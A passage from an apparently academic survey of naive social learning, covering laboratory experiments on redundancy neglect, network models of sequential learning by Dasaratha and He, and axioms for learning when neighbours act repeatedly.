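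For the signals in the simulations, the limit on χ is 0.59. Suppose χ is 0.5, state 0 is true, and a run of early choices has brought public belief in state 1 close to its ceiling of 75 percent. A person then chooses state 0 only if her own signal puts the probability of state 1 below 25 percent. About 44 percent of people receive such a signal and the other 56 percent choose state 1, so state 1's lead tends to grow. With positive probability, the lead never disappears and public belief in state 1 stays near 75 percent. If χ were 0.7, the ceiling would be 65 percent and only 42 percent of people would choose state 1, so the lead would tend to shrink.

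A rational outsider could easily spot the mistake, because 94 percent of people would choose state 1 if it were true. The group misses it because its members look only at how many more people have chosen one state than the other.

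## Laboratory estimates on a fine scale

Two teams of economists had students at University College London give numerical answers, which let the economists estimate how much weight each student gave to the people she watched. One team found that early signals had far too much influence when several people acted at once. The other team studied people who acted one at a time and found that they gave equal weight to all their predecessors' signals, but less than they should have.

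### A task that needs only addition

Eyster and colleagues simulated 100 coin flips for each of 168 students. A participant's signal was the number of heads minus the number of tails. Her target was the sum of her own signal and all the earlier ones, and she had to enter a number as close to it as possible. She saw the earlier participants' entries but not their signals. A perfect entry earned £24, and each unit of error reduced the payment by 25 pence, to a minimum of zero.

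The task has the same structure as learning about two states, because independent signals add up on the log-odds scale. Suppose coins land heads 51 percent of the time in state 1 and 49 percent of the time in state 0. Each extra head adds ln(51/49), or 0.04, to the log odds of state 1, and a signal of +10 puts the probability of state 1 at 60 percent. Eyster and colleagues asked for the sum itself, so participants did not have to convert anything into probabilities. Anyone who understood how the others had reached their entries could find the answer without Bayes' rule. Participants needed statistics only if they suspected that others had made mistakes, because they then had to judge which entries were plausible.

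Half of the participants acted one at a time in games of 24 turns, and the other half acted four at a time in games of six rounds. Each group of twelve played three games, and everyone acted twice per game. Nobody learned any of the targets until all the games were over.

Suppose the first four entries are −8, −10, −6 and 6, and the next participant has a signal of +2. If people act one at a time, the latest entry already includes all four earlier signals, so she should enter 6 + 2 = 8. A naive participant adds all four entries to her own signal and enters −16. But if the four entries come from people who acted simultaneously in the first round, each entry is a separate signal and −16 is correct.

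### One at a time

In a line, the correct rule is to add one's own signal to the latest entry, if everyone else does the same. From the third turn on, 75 percent of entries followed this equilibrium rule exactly, outnumbering exactly naive entries by 14 to 1. Naive entries fell with practice, from 16 in the groups' first games to 6 in the second and 3 in the third.

After the third turn, only 17 percent of entries hit the target, because a participant who relies on the latest entry also passes on any mistake in it. In one game, several people added up all the earlier entries and drove the numbers above 1,800 before others returned to numbers near zero. Of the entries that missed their targets, 72 percent missed in the direction naive inference predicts.

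Participants still gained from watching others, earning £18.25 on average compared with the £16.99 they would have earned using only their own signals. Those who followed the equilibrium rule trusted their predecessors slightly too much, but this cost them only about 5 pence. The rest would have earned £17.16 instead of £15.12 if they had reduced what they inferred from others by 72 percent.

Almost nobody corrected specifically for naive predecessors. If the first three people are naive, the third entry includes the first signal twice, so the fourth person should subtract the first entry from the third before she adds her own signal. Only one of the 441 entries from the fourth turn on fits this kind of reasoning.

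Eyster and colleagues also simulated a line of 48 turns to see whether small errors would build up. The last person earned £8.26 on average, less than the £11.87 she would have earned from her own four signals alone. But the simulation seems to rest on a misprint. In the paper's count of behaviour from the third turn on, the entries for equilibrium play add up to 346, but the printed total is 246. The simulation assumed 81 percent equilibrium, 11 percent naive and 8 percent fully cursed play, while the correct counts give 86, 6 and 8 percent. The simulated line therefore had almost twice the experiment's share of naive people, so the true loss in long lines is probably smaller.

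### Four at a time

When four people act at once, participants have to subtract some of the entries they see. Write Eₜ for the sum of the four entries in round t and Sₜ for the sum of the four signals received in that round. In the first round everyone enters her own signal, so E₁ = S₁. In the second round each person adds S₁ to her own signal. Four people do this, so

E₂ = S₂ + 4S₁.

Someone in the third round needs S₁ + S₂. The second-round entries contain S₁ four times, so she has to take it away three times:

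S₁ + S₂ = E₂ − 3E₁.

The same problem returns in every round, because each of the four latest entries contains everything that came before. The total of all signals up to round t is therefore Eₜ minus three times the total up to the round before. Applying this step repeatedly gives the amount that someone in the sixth round should add to her own signal:

E₅ − 3E₄ + 9E₃ − 27E₂ + 81E₁.

A naive participant adds up the five sums. In the third round she counts each first-round signal five times, once from the first round's entries and four times from the second's. The count grows fivefold with each further round.

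Participants applied the correct rule in 35 percent of third-round entries, where it is easiest to see, and in 10 percent of entries in the last three rounds. Eyster and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that people rationally anti-imitate. In their 2015 draft, they mention two participants who did the full sixth-round calculation correctly. From the third round on, however, naive entries outnumbered equilibrium entries by 3 to 2, and 60 percent of entries fitted none of the rules the experimenters considered.

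Equilibrium entries became more common as participants gained experience. From the third round on, there were 28 naive entries and 4 equilibrium entries in the groups' first games, compared with 21 naive and 29 equilibrium entries in their third games. However, the entries did not become noticeably less extreme, partly because the equilibrium rule works badly when others do not follow it.

In one game, the four first-round signals were −8, −10, −6 and 6, and the second-round entries were roughly correct. In the third round, two people added up everything they saw and entered −98 and −96, when their targets were −18 and −16. By the sixth round, the four targets lay between −30 and −2, but the entries were −34, −1,654, −2,046 and −1,732. The person who entered −2,046 had applied the equilibrium rule perfectly, but the rule multiplies mistakes in earlier entries by 3, 9 or 27, so she ended up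 furthest from her target, further even than the naive person who entered −1,732.

Such extreme numbers were typical. In most games, the average size of the last round's entries was above 500, while the targets were usually between 10 and 70 in size. Eyster and colleagues estimated how much weight each earlier round's signals had in later entries. The correct weight is always 1. The table gives their estimates, with the naive prediction in brackets.

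| Round of the entry | Weight on round 1 signals | Round 2 signals | Round 3 signals | Round 4 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 (5) | | | |
| 4 | 3.1 (25) | 4.0 (5) | | |
| 5 | 13.5 (125) | 9.1 (25) | 6.7 (5) | |
| 6 | 19.6 (625) | 10.1 (125) | 10.4 (25) | −1.6 (5) |

Nine of the ten estimates are above 1, ranging from 3.0 to 19.6. The weights are still far below the naive predictions, because many participants subtracted something or returned to moderate numbers. The estimates for the first two rounds' signals are the most reliable, while those for the third and fourth rounds are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

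On average, third-round participants over-counted the first-round signals even though they gave each second-round entry less than full weight. They gave each second-round entry an average weight of 0.70 and each first-round entry 0.09, where the correct weights are 1 and −3. Because there were four second-round entries, these weights count each first-round signal about 2.9 times (4 × 0.70 + 0.09). The averages combine participants who subtracted the first-round entries with participants who added them, and the 0.09 estimate is imprecise, but it is clearly different from −3.

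Participants in this version earned £14.93 on average, but would have earned £18.32 by entering their own signals. In the last three rounds they earned £8.90 instead of a possible £16.60. They would have done best to all but ignore other people's entries, reducing what they inferred from them by 98 percent.

### Stating probabilities

Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2018), in *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, asked participants for probabilities instead of sums. A good was worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. In lines of up to ten, 119 students took turns stating the probability that it was worth 100. Each privately saw a ball whose colour matched the value 70 percent of the time, and everyone saw the earlier statements. From the second person on, participants stated a probability before and after seeing their own ball, so the first statement reflected only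 what they had learned from others.

Theories of how people learn from others make very different predictions about the tenth person. The table includes the half-weight observer model, which fitted the urn choices in Strasbourg and assumes that people count each action at half strength. It also includes a model by Guarino and Jehiel in which people know how often others take each action in each state, but not how those actions depend on earlier ones.

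| Theory | Tenth person's weight on the first signal | Her weight on the ninth signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rational inference | 1 | 1 |
| Naive inference | 256 | 1 |
| Half-weight observer | 12.8 | 0.5 |
| Guarino and Jehiel | 9 | 1 |
| Overconfidence | k | k |

In the last row, k is a number below 1 that is the same for every predecessor. Angrisani and colleagues use "overconfidence" in a relative sense. A participant weights her own signal correctly but thinks other people are more likely than she is to misread theirs.

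The estimates supported this last theory. The median participant gave all her predecessors' signals about the same weight, 0.49, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.71. She treated a predecessor's signal that was right 70 percent of the time as if it were right 60 percent of the time. She gave her own signal a weight close to 1. Statistical tests rejected naive inference at every position in the line but did not reject equal weights on predecessors' signals at any position. Angrisani and colleagues kept this conclusion when they published the study in 2021.

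Participants had little reason for so much distrust, since only about 6 percent of statements moved in the wrong direction after a signal. They also had no general trouble combining evidence. In a separate treatment, 30 people working alone saw up to four balls and gave each ball about the same weight. That weight was close to 1, except when some people became completely certain after four balls of one colour.

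If everyone reasons like this, the group still learns the truth in the long run. With k = 1/2, a person gives weight 1/2 to the latest statement, 1/4 to the one before it, 1/8 to the one before that, and so on. The weights always sum to less than one, so she does not neglect redundancy in Eyster and Rabin's sense. In this experiment, people late in the line earned a little over 90 percent of what perfectly rational people would have earned. A tenth person who used only her own signal, and used it correctly, would have earned about 85 percent, so watching others helped.

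Under the theory, to arrive at the declining weights, a participant has to know that everyone else discounts their predecessors, and by how much, so that she can work back to each signal. Angrisani and colleagues accept that this assumption is strong but defend it because the model is simple and fits the data.

They also conclude that their results contradict every form of redundancy neglect. Their method cannot support this, because they estimated how the median participant behaved, and a small naive minority could leave the median almost unchanged. In the coin-flip experiment, the median participant in a line also gave the latest entry its correct weight, although a quarter of entries departed from the equilibrium rule and most missed targets were on the naive side. The earnings do rule out a large naive group, because its members would have lost much more in late positions than these participants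 did.

### When the next signal disagrees

*Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment* (De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues, 2018) also examines the second person in these lines. It uses the same sessions of people learning from one another, so the two studies are not independent evidence, but it adds further treatments.

When the second person's ball agreed with what she had concluded from the first person's statement, the median weight she gave it was 0.96. When it disagreed, the weight was 1.70. Suppose she says 70 percent after seeing the first person's statement and then sees a ball that points the other way. The two pieces of evidence are equally strong, so she should say 50 percent, but with a weight of 1.70 she says 36 percent.

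A low opinion of the first person cannot explain this difference. If she thinks he is unreliable, she has already allowed for that in her first statement. Her own ball is equally informative whatever he did, so she should give it the same weight whether or not it agrees with him. People who saw two balls themselves did not react more strongly to disagreement. Their median weight on the second ball was 1.30 when it agreed with the first and 1.00 when it did not.

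De Filippis and colleagues suggest that the second person has several theories about the first and adopts whichever best fits what she has seen. As long as her ball agrees with his statement, she trusts him. When it disagrees, she decides that he probably misread his signal, so she gives up much of what she had learned from him. In the 2022 version, they add that the results do not fit full Bayesian updating, in which she would keep all her theories and update each of them.

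Another 56 students took part in a test of this explanation. The second person now had to say how likely it was that the first had seen a ball indicating a value of 100. If the first person had stated a high probability and the second was 96.5 percent sure that he had seen such a ball, seeing a contrary ball herself should lower her estimate only to about 95 percent. Participants lowered their estimates by much more than Bayes' rule allows.

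People who form a belief on their own often show the opposite bias. In an experiment by Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025), participants misread 19 percent of the signals that contradicted their prior beliefs and behaved as if they had missed 28 percent of all signals. People may defend their own conclusions but abandon those they took from someone else, though the two experiments differ too much to establish this.

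An extra reaction to disagreement would make wrong herds easier to break, but they might still persist. Eyster and Rabin's theorem on redundancy neglect holds even if people over-weight their own signals, as long as there is a fixed limit on how much. In this experiment the weight grew with confidence. A contrary ball had a median weight of 0.96 if the second person had first stated a probability of at most 67 percent for the value she favoured, and 3.34 if she had stated more than 83 percent. If the weight kept growing without limit as people became surer, the theorem would no longer apply. We can't tell from these data whether it would, because they cover only people who had seen a single predecessor.

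### Why the results differ

The two teams disagree less about participants who act one at a time. Both find that naive inference describes few of them. Severe over-counting appeared only when four people acted at once, which Angrisani and colleagues did not study. A participant in a line can do well by relying on the latest person, even without understanding why. This shortcut doesn't exist when four people act at once, so she has to notice that all four used the same earlier entries.

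The remaining difference is that participants trusted their predecessors more in the coin-flip lines than in the probability lines. In the coin-flip lines, the median participant gave the latest entry full weight, when 79 percent would have been best. In the probability lines, the median participant gave predecessors' signals about half the weight they deserved. All the participants came from the same university, so the difference probably comes from the tasks.

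Angrisani and colleagues suggest that addition is easier, so participants got it right and trusted others to do so. The statements of the first people in line support this. After a ball that should have led them to say 70 percent, only about a third answered within five points of that, while 9 percent stayed at 50 and 13 percent said 100. People who see such answers have reason to wonder how their predecessors were thinking, even if nearly all of them moved in the right direction. The second people in line seem to have wondered, because they gave a cautious statement between 50 and 67 percent only about half the weight of a full signal, although it revealed the same ball as a bolder statement.

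Feedback may also have mattered. Participants in the probability experiment played 15 or 30 rounds and saw the true value and their own payoff after each one. A naive person who had been nearly certain and wrong would have found out at once. The coin-flip participants played three games without feedback, but naive entries in their lines still became rarer. The answer scale may have mattered too, because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, while a sum can grow without limit. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

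Angrisani and colleagues describe two more experiments that count against naive inference when people act in sequence. Çelen and Kariv had each participant choose a cut-off before she saw her signal, and the signal then determined which of two actions she took. The cut-off reveals her belief more precisely than a simple choice does. Participants gave their predecessors' choices too little weight. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck found that participants did much better when they saw at least part of the sequence of earlier choices than when they saw only a total, although a naive observer would have no use for the order.

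People also have difficulty with shared sources when they don't have to think about other people's reasoning. Enke and Zimmermann studied how people combine signals that draw on a common source. Eyster and colleagues report that participants in that study neglected the correlation and counted the common source twice.

Suppose one instrument gives a reading of 40, and two reports each average that reading with a new one. The reports give 60 and 80, so the new readings were 80 and 120, and the average of the three readings is 80. Someone who averages 40, 60 and 80 instead gets 60, because she gives the first reading two thirds of the total weight rather than one third. To correct this, she has to remove the shared reading from each report, just as the third-round participants had to subtract the first-round entries.

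If people make this mistake even with mechanical reports, a false belief that others ignore what they see cannot fully explain over-counting. Telling the participants who acted four at a time that the others had also been watching might then help little, unless they could also see which signals the entries shared.

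## Networks in which each person acts once

People usually see only some of those who chose before them. A shopper, for example, knows what her friends bought but not what everyone else bought. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Krishna Dasaratha and Kevin He worked out how often naive people go wrong in any observation network where each person acts once and actions reveal beliefs. Eyster and Rabin's theorem on redundancy neglect establishes only that the chance of a lasting mistake is above zero.

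### Counting paths

As before, let aᵢ and sᵢ be the log odds of person i's action and signal. Let Mᵢⱼ be the weight that person i gives to the action of an earlier person j. It is 0 if she does not see j and 1 if she takes j's action at full strength. A naive person adds up what she sees:

aᵢ = sᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼaⱼ, summing over everyone before her.

Weights between 0 and 1 describe someone who is naive and also underestimates how precise other people's signals are. The half-weight observer from the urn experiments gives every action she sees a weight of 1/2.

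If a and s are the lists of everyone's actions and signals, and M is the table of weights, then a = s + Ma. Solving for a gives

a = (I − M)⁻¹s = (I + M + M² + M³ + …)s,

where I is the identity matrix. M contains the direct links, M² the chains of two links, M³ the chains of three, and so on. The weight of person j's signal in person i's action is therefore the number of paths that lead from i back to j. If some links have weights below 1, each path counts for the product of the weights along it.

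Take the four people from the earlier example of anti-imitation. Persons 2 and 3 see person 1, and person 4 sees all three. The matrix (I − M)⁻¹ is then:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₄ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Person 4 counts the first signal three times because it reaches her by three paths, one directly from person 1, one through person 2 and one through person 3. If person 3 also saw person 2, there would be a fourth path, from 4 to 3 to 2 to 1, and person 4 would give the signals of persons 1, 2, 3 and 4 weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, in that order.

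To turn weights into error rates, Dasaratha and He assume that each signal is a number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Its mean is 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 0. Its log odds are the number multiplied by 2/σ², so they are normally distributed too. If a person gives the signals weights b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, she favours the true state with probability

Φ((1/σ) · Σb/√(Σb²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The ratio (Σb)²/Σb² is the number of signals that would be equally reliable if she pooled them with equal weights. The next table uses this measure for person 4. The rational figures follow the method of Dasaratha and He (2019), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*.

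| Whom person 4 sees | Naive weights on the four signals | Pooled signals, naive | Pooled signals, rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 2 and 3 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Persons 1, 2 and 3 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Persons 1, 2 and 3, and person 3 also sees person 2 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

Seeing person 1 helps a rational person 4, who can then subtract the evidence that persons 2 and 3 share, but it hurts a naive person 4, who counts that evidence once more. Guo, Xiong and Gao (2026) prove in *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* that when people choose between two options, a rational person never becomes less accurate by seeing more people, as long as everyone else's links stay the same. This guarantee does not extend to naive people.

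The difference grows with the number of people who share a source. Suppose ten people each saw the same first person, and someone later sees all ten. If she cannot see the first person, her final belief is as accurate as 4.6 pooled signals if she is rational and 4.0 if she is naive. If she can also see the first person, the figures are 12 and 3.7.

### When the influence of early signals fades

The influence of person i on a later person n is i's share of all the paths that start from n. In the four-person example, person 1 has an influence of one half on person 4, since three of the six paths lead to person 1. (The count includes person 4's own signal as a path of length zero.)

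People learn completely if someone who acts late enough is almost sure to be nearly certain of the truth. Dasaratha and He prove that this happens if and only if each individual's influence on later people shrinks to zero. They assume that some early person influences everyone who acts late enough, at least indirectly and by some minimum amount. Without this assumption, infinitely many people might see nobody and know only their own signals.

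The number of pooled signals explains why. If nobody's share of the paths is more than ε, then Σb² is at most ε(Σb)², so the result is at least as reliable as 1/ε pooled signals, a number that grows without limit as ε shrinks. But if one person's share stays at ε or above, Σb² is at least ε²(Σb)², and the result is never more reliable than 1/ε² pooled signals. For example, if one person's share never falls below a tenth, everyone after her is limited to the equivalent of at most 100 signals.

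This condition usually fails. If, from some point on, the weights each person gives to others sum to at least 1 + ε, the people before that point together keep at least ε/(1 + ε) of the influence. The number of paths grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε with each step back, so paths reach the earliest people faster than they end with those in between. If everyone from the third person on sees at least two others at full weight, the first two signals have at least half the influence no matter how many people follow.

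Spreading the weight widely doesn't help. An earlier draft of *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* considers people who divide a fixed total weight d equally among all their predecessors. Eyster and Rabin's theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns the weight people give to a fixed number of recent predecessors, and here that weight shrinks to zero. But people can still become certain of the wrong state whenever d is above 1. With d = 2, the first person's signal has half the influence, the second's a sixth and the third's a twelfth, and the whole line is as informative as about 3.5 pooled signals. With d = 1, people learn completely, but extremely slowly. Each signal's weight is 1 divided by its position in line, so after a thousand people the group has learned only as much as it would from 27 pooled signals.

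Complete learning is just as delicate when people give more weight to recent actions. Suppose person i gives person j's action a weight of δ^(i−j), so that the weights are δ, δ², δ³ and so on, going back from the latest. Person n can compute her log odds from the previous person's, because they see almost the same actions:

aₙ = sₙ + 2δaₙ₋₁ − δsₙ₋₁.

Each step therefore multiplies an old signal's weight by 2δ. If δ is 0.6, the factor is 1.2 and early signals dominate, so even a very long line does only as well as someone with 11 pooled signals. If δ is 0.4, the factor is 0.8 and old signals gradually lose their influence. Beliefs then never settle, and each person late in the line does about as well as someone with 6 pooled signals. The group learns the truth only when δ = 1/2, because all earlier signals then keep the same weight.

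People reach this exact balance if they all discount their predecessors' signals by half, roughly as the median participant in Angrisani and colleagues' experiment did. With a different discount, the weights on statements would no longer follow the pattern δ, δ², δ³, but would still sum to almost 1, and the group would still learn. People reach the balance more easily if they adjust for how others learn, which naive people do not do.

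### Denser networks are faster and more often wrong

The simplest way to vary the density of a network is to give every possible link the same weight q. Let Pₙ be what person n concludes from others, so that Pₙ = q(a₁ + … + aₙ₋₁). The next person sees one more action:

Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ + qaₙ = (1 + q)Pₙ + qsₙ.

This is the doubling rule again, with 1 + q in place of 2. Each signal has 1 + q times the weight of the next one. If r = 1/(1 + q), the weights are in the proportions 1, r, r², r³ and so on. In a long line, Σb is 1/(1 − r) and Σb² is 1/(1 − r²), which gives the same number of pooled signals as an excess weight of q did earlier:

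(Σb)²/Σb² = (1 + r)/(1 − r) = (q + 2)/q.

Everyone eventually becomes certain of one state or the other, and the probability that it is the wrong one is

Φ(−(1/σ) · √((q + 2)/q)).

This probability rises with q. The table shows how often people at different positions favour the wrong state when σ = 2, which makes a private signal right 69 percent of the time.

| Link weight q | 2nd person | 5th | 10th | 20th | 50th | Long run |
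|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 16% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 27% | 22% | 12% | 0.3% | 0.07% |

With full weight on every link, learning nearly stops by the fifth person. With a weight of 0.05, the tenth person is still less accurate than she would be with full weight, but the fiftieth is almost never wrong. Dasaratha and He prove that for any number of early people, there is a weight low enough to make all of them after the first less accurate than in a given denser network, while people far enough down the line are more accurate. At q = 0, however, the benefit disappears because nobody learns from anyone else.

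A link weight can represent the chance that one person sees another, or how much she discounts what she sees. If it represents discounting, naive people who distrust one another do better in the long run. The proof applies only to fixed weights, but simulations of random networks, in which each link exists with probability q, gave the same ranking.

Density affects rational people differently. Dasaratha and He studied rational people who arrive in successive generations and see some of the generation before. In a denser network, each person sees more actions, but the people she sees also share more sources, which she can't separate out. In symmetric networks of this kind, each new generation eventually adds at most two signals to what people know, however large the generation is. People keep learning, though perhaps slowly, because each generation also adds at least one signal. A rational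 person can always copy one neighbour and add her own signal.

### Two groups

Many networks consist of groups whose members mostly watch one another. In Dasaratha and He's model, odd-numbered people belong to one group and even-numbered people to another. Links within a group have weight qₛ and links between the groups have weight q_d.

Person n sees everything that person n−2 saw, and also the actions of persons n−2 and n−1. The weight bₙ of an early signal therefore follows the rule

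bₙ = q_d bₙ₋₁ + (1 + qₛ)bₙ₋₂.

In the long run it grows at each step by a factor ζ that satisfies ζ² = q_dζ + 1 + qₛ, or

ζ = (q_d + √(q_d² + 4qₛ + 4))/2.

The published proof omits the square on q_d under the root, but its conclusions still hold. People settle on the wrong state less often when this growth is slower. Raising either weight speeds up the growth, and raising q_d speeds it up more. A more segregated society is therefore less likely to settle on the wrong state if people's total links stay roughly the same. The table gives examples, again for σ = 2.

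| Weight within groups | Weight between groups | Pooled signals | Wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 4.4 | 14.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 13.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 5.4 | 12.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 5.7 | 11.7% |

The benefit is modest here, but it can be larger when people give full weight to their own group's actions. Each group on its own would go wrong 19 percent of the time. Links between the groups with a weight of 0.01 reduce this to 11 percent, because the groups act almost independently at first and later combine what they have learned.

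The two groups combine their information, however weak the links between them. Once one group is sure enough, its members' statements become so extreme that even a small fraction of their log odds sways the other group. The belief of someone who acts late also depends mainly on long paths through the network, and these cross between the groups so often that it hardly matters which group she belongs to.

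This changes when people have only two actions and cannot show how sure they are. Suppose people see each member of their own group with probability 75 percent and each member of the other group with probability 25 percent. Suppose also that, by chance, the first 20 people in one group have all chosen A and the first 20 in the other have all chosen B. The next person in the first group sees, on average, 15 choices of A and 5 of B. With σ = 2, a naive observer treats each choice as evidence of 2.24 to 1 for the action chosen, so the ten extra choices of A give her odds of about 3,200 to 1 in favor of A. She would choose B only if her own signal were more than seven standard deviations from its average.

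Each further pair of choices makes both groups more confident. Contrary signals strong enough to break the pattern become rare so quickly that, with positive probability, none ever arrives. The two groups then disagree forever, even though each person late in the line sees many members of the other group choosing differently. Dasaratha and He point out that, by an earlier theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues, rational people in the same random network would almost surely come to agree.

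The disagreement occurs only if both groups are limited to two actions. In an earlier draft, Dasaratha and He show that if one group can state any probability and the other can only choose between A and B, the second group always ends up following the first. A naive observer gives each choice of A or B the same limited weight, so a single statement of near-certainty can outweigh any number of these choices.

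### An experiment with sparse and dense networks

Dasaratha and He (2019) tested the prediction that people late in the line do worse in denser networks in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*. They recruited 1,040 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and placed them in lines of 40. Each person took part in ten lines, always in the same position, and earned 25 cents for each correct guess about which of two states was true. Participants had a 25 percent chance of seeing each earlier guess in 130 sparse networks and a 75 percent chance in 130 dense ones. They knew this probability but not who had seen whom. Their private signals had σ = 2, and the instructions explained what each signal alone implied about the two states.

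Before collecting the data, Dasaratha and He had registered the accuracy of the last eight people in each line as their main measure.

| Last eight people | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of participants | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Gain over the 69.15% expected from a private signal alone | 8.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Accuracy if everyone were naive | 88% | 78% |
| Accuracy if everyone were rational | no separate figure | at least 97% |

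Participants in sparse networks thus gained about twice as much from others. Naive inference predicts this advantage, but the estimate is imprecise. The gap in accuracy is 4.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 8.6.

Some of the gap also seems to be luck. In the last eight positions, participants went against their own signals 138 times in the sparse networks and 136 times in the dense ones, out of 1,040 guesses in each type of network. They were right in 82 percent of those cases in the sparse networks and 71 percent in the dense ones. These counts imply that the signals happened to be right 69.4 percent of the time in the sparse networks and 67.7 percent in the dense ones. Compared with always following their own signals, participants gained 8.5 percentage points of accuracy in the sparse networks and 5.6 in the dense ones.

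People went against their own signals equally often in dense and sparse networks, but they were right less often when they did so in dense ones. These counts also rule out the rival explanation that people in dense networks were overwhelmed and ignored others more often.

Dasaratha and He calculated that rational people in the dense networks would be right at least 96.8 percent of the time by the 33rd position. This lower bound is the accuracy of people who use only their own signal and the most recent guess they saw. Sparser links could therefore raise rational accuracy by only about 3 points. The gap between the treatments does not rule out an effect that small, but an accuracy of 73 percent is far below the rational prediction.

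The timing of the gains fits naive inference better than their size does. From the 10th to the 20th position, accuracy was slightly higher in the dense networks (73.2 percent) than in the sparse ones (72.2 percent). The sparse networks overtook them after that, later than in the naive model. The delay makes sense if people rely on their own signals more than the naive model assumes, and participants went against their signals only 37 percent as often as naive people would have.

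Dasaratha and He also tested whether early mistakes spread further in dense networks. For each misleading signal among the first eight people, the last eight were about 2.4 percentage points less accurate in dense networks, with almost no effect in sparse networks. The difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.09). Accuracy also varied more from line to line in the dense networks, as expected if whole lines herd on either the right or the wrong answer.

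### What else could explain the result

Dasaratha and He ran a second experiment in 2020, with 624 people, to test whether dense networks do harm simply because a long list of guesses confuses people. This time the first 32 people in each line saw nobody, so their guesses were independent. Later participants saw each of these guesses with a probability of either 25 or 75 percent. More links now helped: 72.5 percent of guesses were correct in the dense version and 68.2 percent in the sparse one. The earlier harm therefore probably came from the overlap between guesses rather than their number.

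The second experiment also shows how little people used what they saw. Naive inference is correct when guesses are independent, so naive participants should have done well. The first 32 people followed their own signals only 82 percent of the time, which would make their guesses about 62 percent accurate if their mistakes were unrelated to the strength of their signals. Even at that accuracy, someone who sensibly combined eight such guesses with her own signal would be right roughly 80 percent of the time, or roughly 90 percent of the time with 24 guesses. Participants in the sparse version, who saw eight guesses on average, did no better than they could have with their signals alone.

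Some participants may have ignored others. This would explain the small gains in both experiments without changing the prediction about density. Naive people are more often wrong when links are stronger, even if they alternate in a fixed pattern with people who follow only their own signals. Milder redundancy neglect could also produce the observed difference. A mixture of naive people and sophisticated people who wrongly assume that everyone else is rational could produce it too, since the sophisticated people would pass on the naive people's mistakes instead of correcting them.

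The explanation that people reason correctly but know that others make mistakes is harder to judge, because nobody has worked out how density would affect such people in random networks of this size. Noisy guesses would lower their accuracy, and Dasaratha and He's lower bound for rational people does not apply to them.

The result may also depend on people acting only once. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2025) reports a laboratory study of 18-person networks in which participants could keep revising their guesses. Groups learned best when everyone could see everyone else.

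## Networks in which neighbours act repeatedly

When people can revise their choices, a person's first choice influences her neighbours, and she then observes their reactions. A naive person treats those reactions as new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues name Bala and Goyal (1998) as an early model of this kind, but its agents also receive fresh information every period. Mueller-Frank and Neri omit this information to study how well a network uses what its members knew at the start.

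In the model described earlier, each person receives a single signal, and everyone chooses between A and B at the same time in every period. Naive people read each neighbour's latest choice as if it were that neighbour's first. Links run both ways, and a chain of links connects any two people.

### Three axioms and a strict test

Mueller-Frank and Neri do not assume naive inference from the outset. They consider all rules that satisfy three axioms:

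- Markov property: a person's choice depends only on the actions of the previous period.
- Stationarity: she uses the same rule in every period.
- Locality: she responds only to her own action and her neighbours' actions, whatever the rest of the network looks like, and each of these actions must make a difference in at least some situations.

Under this definition, a rule achieves learning if, on every connected network and for every possible list of first-period actions, everyone eventually settles on the action that is best given that list. The definition uses first-period actions because a choice between A and B may not reveal how strong the signal behind it was, and later choices cannot recover that information. A group can therefore learn in this sense and still settle on the wrong action if its first choices were misleading.

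### When one choice settles the matter

By Theorem 1, a rule satisfying the axioms can achieve learning only in an environment with Bayesian contagion. This means that one of the two actions, say B, is best whenever at least one person chose it in the first period, even if everyone else chose A.

Suppose the two options are equally likely to be better. If B is better, 10 percent of people receive a signal for B, and if A is better, only 1 percent do. Everyone else receives a weak signal for A. A first choice of B then multiplies the odds on B by 10, while a first choice of A divides them by 1.1. One B outweighs up to 24 A choices, so contagion holds in groups of up to 25 people. The paper gives this limit as 31, but its formula yields 25. When A is better, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one person in a group of 25 receives a misleading signal for B, which makes the best response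 to the first choices wrong.

The proof uses a star, in which one person at the centre is linked to everyone else and the others are linked only to her. Under locality, someone at the edge who disagrees with the centre can neither always keep her own choice nor always copy the centre, because either rule would ignore one of the two actions. She must therefore resolve every such disagreement in favour of the same option, say B. Everyone at the edge must favour the same option, or two of them could get stuck on different ones. If the first choices differ, someone at the edge has either chosen B or seen the centre choose it, and she chooses B from then on. The group can therefore agree only on B, which is the right outcome only if B is best after every initial disagreement.

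By Theorem 2, any rule that treats all the actions in a neighbourhood alike and achieves learning must be naive inference. In a contagion environment, a naive person chooses B whenever she sees it. Suppose somebody used another rule and stayed with A after seeing some mixture of A and B. If she is at the centre of a star with that mixture around her, the people at the edge who chose A see only A and keep it, those who chose B keep B despite seeing her choose A, and the group stays divided forever. If everyone is naive, B spreads from neighbour to neighbour and soon reaches the whole group.

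The conditions for contagion become very strict as groups grow. If one choice of B multiplies the odds that B is better by 10, it can outweigh 999 choices of A only if signals for B are so rare that about one person in 390 receives one even when B is better.

### Eleven people in a ring

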